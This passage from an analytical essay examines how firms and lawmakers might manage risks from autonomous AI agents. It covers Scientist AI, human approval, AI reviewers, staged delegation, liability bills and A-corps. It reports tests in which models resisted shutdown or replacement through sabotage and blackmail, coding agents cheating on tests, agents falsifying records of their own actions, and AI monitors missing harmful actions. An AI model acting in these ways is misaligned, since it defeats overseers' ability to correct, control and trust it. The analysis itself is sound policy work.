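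Hadfield and Koh's evidence comes mostly from tests. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025), models from several developers acted against their principals when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, but not when they faced neither. Hadfield and Koh also mention similar tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to switch it off.

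These tests show that models can work against the people they serve. They are weaker evidence of a lasting hidden goal, because the researchers supplied the threat and the opportunity. A model trained on many stories about machines fighting for survival may act one out when a test presents a similar situation. Establishing a lasting goal would require finding the same model pursuing it in unrelated situations, including ones in which nobody had mentioned replacement. A firm would still be right to worry that an agent can work against it, since a single act of sabotage can cause a loss.

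### How errors change on long tasks

An agent that fails because it pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to separate misdirected agents from erratic ones. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

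Suppose a shopping agent should pay 360 euros for a phone. One agent pays 400 every time. Its bias is 40 and its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is also zero. Another pays 320 half the time and 400 the other half. Its average is right, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The squared error is 1,600 in both cases. The first agent behaves as if it wanted to pay too much, while the second doesn't seem to be aiming at a wrong price.

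The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science and general knowledge questions, repaired software and responded to questions about AI risk. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But among runs of the same task, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

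Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As those models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

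Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails, it may look more like an industrial accident than like a system consistently pursuing a wrong goal. That would make Christiano's influence-seekers less likely, since a system that drifts from one aim to another can't accumulate much influence.

But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes steadier. Suppose a model's error falls from 100 to 10, with bias² down from 80 to 2 and variance down from 20 to 8. Its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 80 per cent, yet its results scatter less. The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers did not think the training had rewarded a wrong goal in any important way. They warn that where training does reward a wrong goal, bias could come to dominate as models improve. The coding agents that learn to cheat on tests were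 trained in this way.

An erratic agent is not necessarily less harmful than a misdirected one. Its errors can cancel out. Over 1,000 purchases, the shopping agent that alternates between paying 320 and 400 euros averages 360 per purchase, while the one that always pays 400 spends 40,000 euros more in total. But an agent that deletes a database in one run out of 1,000 is also erratic, and later good runs don't bring the data back.

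The Hugging Face agents stayed on one project for days, which seems to contradict these results. Most of them ran on a newer and unusually persistent model, but they also worked together. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers of several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs, so the average of 16 runs had a sixteenth of the variance of a single run. Averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, but the researchers expected other ways of correcting errors to help too. Agents can correct errors by sharing notes, testing each other's ideas and taking over unfinished work. A thousand agents may keep to a goal that any one of them would have lost track of, so the incoherence of single runs protects a principal less once agents can communicate.

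## Ways to keep the gain and reduce the risk

Warnings alone rarely stop a developer from launching a dangerous agent when its gain outweighs the share of the harm it takes into account. A remedy can change that decision by offering a safer system that earns nearly as much, by making harm less likely at a cost below the gain, or by making the developer take more of the harm into account. Any other remedy, like the voluntary pauses of 2026, depends on the goodwill of every company that could build the agent, because each must give up the gain voluntarily.

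### An AI that explains but does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building "Scientist AI", an AI that pursues no goals in the world. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a new seal would stop a battery from failing. The system might give a 60 per cent probability to the theory that the old seal leaks and 40 per cent to other causes. If a new seal would work 90 per cent of the time under the first theory and 10 per cent under the others, the overall probability that it works is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have answered 90 per cent.

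Karnofsky's tool also left the acting to people, but its makers could spoil it by training it to win users' approval. Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI only to explain data accurately, with an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. They also worry about self-fulfilling forecasts. If a system predicts that a candidate will lose, her supporters may stay at home, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make such predictions. They propose asking the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't affect anything.

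The 2025 paper argues that such a system would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. This claim is theoretical, and it depends on developers choosing the right objective and on training getting close enough to the solution. The paper sets out a research plan and does not report tests of a finished system.

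Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping to build more intelligent AI safely. A drug company might well pay for the first. Bengio's group argues that a system that predicts well can also design experiments, without training by trial and error in the world. If they are right, they have answered Gwern's claim that acting makes a system more intelligent, but not his point about speed, since someone still has to run the experiments. A company whose rivals let agents run the laboratory all night might not be satisfied with a system that only explains.

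Buyers have a stronger reason to pay for the second use, because they can keep the agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Suppose an action is worth 20 euros to a firm but could do 10,000 euros of damage. The firm should block it if the probability of damage is above 0.2 per cent. But if outsiders bear nine tenths of the damage, a firm that counts only its own losses will set the limit at 2 per cent. Even with a perfectly honest estimate, it will then allow an action with a 1 per cent chance of damage, which gains the firm 20 euros but does 100 euros of damage on average.

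### Who decides when an AI only advises

Firms could also use ordinary models only as advisers, and accept the loss of output that Ide and Talamàs calculated. People would then keep the right to decide, but they might not control the decisions in practice. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A minister who signs 200 letters a day has formal authority over all of them, but the officials who draft them have real authority over most.

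Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. Real authority goes to whoever has the information and the initiative, so an AI system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire it even if a manager approves every decision.

Suppose a manager approves 100 purchases a month and has time to investigate 20 of them. Her AI adviser always recommends a supplier that charges 50 euros too much per purchase. She corrects the 20 purchases she investigates and approves the other 80 as recommended, so the firm loses 4,000 euros. An agent with the same bias would have lost it 5,000. Although she approves every purchase, she prevents only a fifth of the loss. If each investigation takes more than 50 euros' worth of her time, the firm would do better to let the agent buy.

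Park is mainly concerned with biases from the company that trained the model. He tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model to values its developer has chosen. The models chose between two options in 20 business scenarios, and Park checked whether a change of circumstances, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, reversed their recommendations. Alignment made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a second test, alignment changed how models ranked the interests of groups affected by a decision.

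Park calculates how far circumstances must move a model before it changes its mind. If it recommends an option with probability p when the description is neutral, the distance to an even split is

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is 0.51 when p is 90 per cent, 1.61 when it is 99 per cent and 2.76 when it is 99.9 per cent. By rewording her question, a manager may therefore shift a model's choice if it leans towards one option, but have little effect if it is almost certain.

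Some of this rigidity is useful because it also keeps a model from recommending something dangerous, a trade-off Park acknowledges. His evidence on the commercial models is indirect, since he could not compare them with versions without alignment training. Managers can also reject advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, people often changed or ignored their adviser's proposals, but they were playing with their own chips and could judge each trade for themselves. Advice protects a buyer best when she can get information elsewhere, for example from another company's adviser.

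### What human approval costs

A firm that lets an agent act can require a person to approve each step. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention.

Most requests are probably harmless, so the acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does suggest why they stop reading. Suppose reading a request takes ten seconds, which costs 17 cents at 60 euros an hour. If one request in 500 would do 500 euros of damage, reading each one prevents up to 1 euro of damage on average and is worth the time. If the agent improves and only one request in 5,000 is harmful, reading each one prevents at most 10 cents of damage on average, which is less than it costs. A sensible user will then stop reading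 and miss the rare harmful request.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a review by another AI model. It lets harmless actions, such as reading files, proceed without review. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

The table uses these error rates to compare four ways of handling 10,000 actions, 20 of which would each do 500 euros of damage. All figures except the error rates are invented. A careful user takes ten seconds per action and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, while a tired user takes three seconds and catches 30 per cent. Each wrongly blocked action costs 1 euro, and the table excludes computing costs.

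| Who reviews the actions | Cost of reviewing | Damage that gets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A tired user | 500 | 7,000 | 7,500 |
| A careful user | 1,667 | 1,000 | 2,667 |
| The AI reviewer | 40 | 1,700 | 1,740 |

The AI reviewer costs least here. But if each harmful action did 5,000 euros of damage, the total cost would be 17,040 euros with the AI reviewer and 11,667 euros with a careful user. Anthropic warns that auto mode cannot replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

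The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may want it to delete only the copies on her own computer. The reviewer is also a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

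Firms may have little choice but to use AI reviewers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents' speed and volume of work often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Yet since November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has required a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk uses, particularly in health, law and finance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. The rule gives that person formal authority, but someone with 200 recommendations to review in an afternoon may have little real authority over them.

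If a person must approve every action, the buyer gives up speed. A reviewer that interrupts people only for risky actions preserves most of that speed, so the buyer has a reason to use one even if no rule requires it. But she will still pay mainly for protection against her own losses.

### Delegating in stages

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe how a buyer could give an agent more authority as it earns trust. A firm that wants an agent to buy its office equipment could apply their proposals as follows:

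1. The firm divides the job into parts whose results someone can check. "Buy good laptops" is too vague, but "find five laptops that meet this list" and "pay the invoice if it matches the order" are not.
2. It gives the agent only the permissions each part requires, and only for as long as that part takes. While comparing prices, for example, the agent can read shops' pages but can't pay. If it passes some of the work to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions needed for that work.
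3. It starts with a low limit, such as 50 euros per order, and raises the limit as the agent builds a good record. If the agent suddenly becomes unreliable, the firm withdraws its permissions.
4. The agent provides proof that it has finished. The firm can check the result itself or pay an auditor. For some calculations, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof, which shows that a program ran correctly without revealing the data.
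5. A third party holds the payment, along with a deposit from the agent's side. If the firm disputes the work, it pays a matching deposit, and a panel decides who loses money.

The deposit gives the agent's supplier a reason to do honest work only if the buyer has a fair chance of detecting bad work. The supplier described earlier saved 80 cents per job by secretly using a weak model. If the buyer catches this half the time, a deposit of just over $1.60 makes the cheating unprofitable. If she catches it one time in 20, the deposit must exceed $16, for a job that costs about a dollar. Deposits therefore work best for jobs that are easy to check, which are also the jobs where the buyer least needs them.

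A good record on small jobs may also be weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones. Even 300 faultless purchases don't rule out a fault rate of almost 1 per cent. A 1 per cent fault rate would cost at most 50 cents per order on average if the orders were 50 euros each, but could cost 500 euros per order if they were 50,000 euros each. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only easy tasks. An agent that behaved well only to gain authority, as Christiano feared, would also pass the early stages.

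When agents hire other agents, the user may not know who is doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything the agents below it do, or stop and ask the user for new authority. Too many stops would bring back approval fatigue, so they recommend interrupting people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty is high.

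This remedy lets the buyer keep much of the gain from autonomy, because the agent works alone wherever its work is easy to check or undo. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may skip expensive safety checks to compete on price or speed, and they want mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions. They have not tested their proposed framework. Claude Code's users already give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether this gradual increase reduces their losses.

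### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability changes a developer's decision more directly, because a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has to take all of that harm into account. But the law has to choose who pays. Suppose a developer can fix a fault for 1 million euros, while its 100,000 business customers could each protect themselves for 100 euros, or 10 million in total. The developer should pay for the harm, because it can prevent it more cheaply. But if a customer gives an agent the password to its live database for no good reason, the customer should pay, because it could have prevented the harm at no cost.

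Liability may not make a firm spend enough on safety, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $500 million could spend $3 million on a safeguard that halves a 1 per cent risk of $5 billion in damage. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $25 million. But the firm can lose only $500 million, so its own expected loss would fall by only $2.5 million. That is less than the safeguard's price, so the firm doesn't buy it.

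Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the law required a policy that paid victims up to $2 billion, the safeguard would cut the insurer's expected payments by $10 million. If the insurer passed on even a third of that saving as a lower premium, the safeguard would be worth buying for the firm. The insurer would need to be able to check that the firm used the safeguard, and the policy would cover less than half of the disaster's damage. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which suggests that a much higher limit might not be available.

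### What American law says about agents

American law already makes companies responsible for much of what their agents do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a contract made by a company's software can bind the company even if no person reviewed it. It also cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

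Hacking laws are harder to apply, because they generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. A company whose agent breaks into a server to finish a task may not have known about it. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

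- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that committed or attempted hacking offences.

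The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discusses a separate bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act.

Hawley predicts that developers would take more care in how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This is plausible, but the bill's standard leaves some harm uncompensated. Suppose a rich developer would gain $10 million from an agent, before spending $3 million on reasonable safeguards that cut the agent's expected harm from $50 million to $25 million. Those safeguards meet the bill's standard, so the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm. It launches the agent and gains $7 million, while outsiders bear an expected loss of $25 million. Under strict liability, even a careful developer must pay for the harm its agent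 causes, so this one would not launch.

Murphy says the bill would make the heads of AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Prison could deter executives even when the damage exceeds everything their company owns. But the bill covers hacking, so it would do little about the gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Terms that make the customer responsible

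While Congress considers making developers pay for AI mistakes, suppliers are using contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes a large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, also place responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). A business that disagrees must stop using Meta's products commercially, which most can't realistically do.

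OpenAI revised the terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November. The new terms release OpenAI from certain claims arising from a customer's "Business Agent", a chatbot for that business. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the original terms were broader. Lawyers thought those terms could limit unrelated claims, including some over content that businesses had published before signing up. OpenAI said it had not intended to limit unrelated claims.

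Anthropic's terms, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms*, tell customers not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A customer who followed this advice would have to check everything the agent did and lose much of the time it was meant to save her. Anthropic's terms for schools also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

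Such terms do little harm if customers understand the risk and can choose another supplier. In the example of the fault that costs 1 million euros to fix, the 100,000 customers would each pay up to 100 euros more for a product without it, so the developer would gain by fixing it. But customers who don't know about the fault won't pay extra, so the developer can save the million by leaving it in. Tomašev and colleagues use "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person has little control but takes the blame. An employee who clicks "accept" on an agent's every action could easily end up in that position.

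Congress could also restrict such terms. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would also classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

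### Holding the AI system accountable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that making people pay won't be enough. They imagine a man in 2030 who asks an AI agent to improve his internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which work with systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and the records don't show which program decided to use the network or for whom.

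The law would first have to trace each AI system's actions to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. But even that person or company may have been unable to prevent the harm. They compare this to a shop whose employee attacks someone. The shop can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee knows what he is planning and can decide not to do it. So they also want the law to give AI systems themselves a reason to avoid causing harm.

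A penalty works only if it hinders whoever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins want the same thing and don't care which of them gets it, the law has to punish both. For AI, the law would have to find out which copies and programs share a goal, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity.

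One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would require a digital certificate that could be traced to the A-corp and its owners. The systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the A-corp's resources. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money.

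Kolt objected that fines don't deter software that doesn't value money. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a fine can deter it even if it doesn't value money for its own sake. They have also built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This shows that models can respond to penalties in a simulated choice, but it is weaker evidence that the threat of a lawsuit next year would restrain an agent in the middle of a task.

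People fear punishment partly because they will still be there to suffer it. An agent whose goal ends with today's task has no use for next year's computing power, so threatening to withhold it wouldn't deter the agent. A penalty also wouldn't reliably deter a system that drifts between goals, as the models Hägele and colleagues tested tended to do on long tasks. Some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, so punishing them one at a time might have achieved little.

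Like other defendants, an A-corp can't lose more than it owns, which limits how well penalties deter it. Suppose an A-corp owns $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of losing it all if it commits a fraud. The expected loss of $200,000 would deter it from a fraud worth $100,000 but not from one worth $300,000. Giving it more to lose would strengthen the deterrent, but would also put more wealth under the control of AI systems, which Christiano feared would gather wealth and influence. The deterrent also relies on AI systems protecting their resources, and Bengio and colleagues consider self-preservation one of the main dangers of AI agents.

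### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Agency problem it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Research funders, and buyers who give up execution or pay for a guardrail | Agents with goals of their own | Theoretical arguments and a research plan |
| AI that only advises | Buyers, through lost output | Hidden action, but not hidden information | Players often changed or ignored advice, but Park found that models' recommendations can be hard to shift |
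| Human approval | Users, through lost time | Hidden action | Users accept 93 per cent of requests; an AI reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 harmful actions |
| Staged delegation | Buyers, who pay for checks, and suppliers, who pay deposits | Hidden action and vague instructions | A proposal without a test |
| Liability and insurance | Developers or operators, up to the value of their assets and insurance | Suppliers' moral hazard and harm to outsiders | Courts can assign responsibility, but the effect on AI developers is still a prediction |
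| A-corps | The A-corp, and so its owners | Decisions that no person could have prevented | An online simulation |

Some of these remedies would work better together. If the selfish firm that allowed actions with up to a 2 per cent chance of damage had to pay for all the damage, it would lower its limit to 0.2 per cent and have a reason to buy a more accurate guardrail. Staged delegation would produce records of who authorised what, which insurers need to set premiums and courts need to decide who pays. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes falsified records of their own actions, so insurers and courts would need records that the agents can't change.
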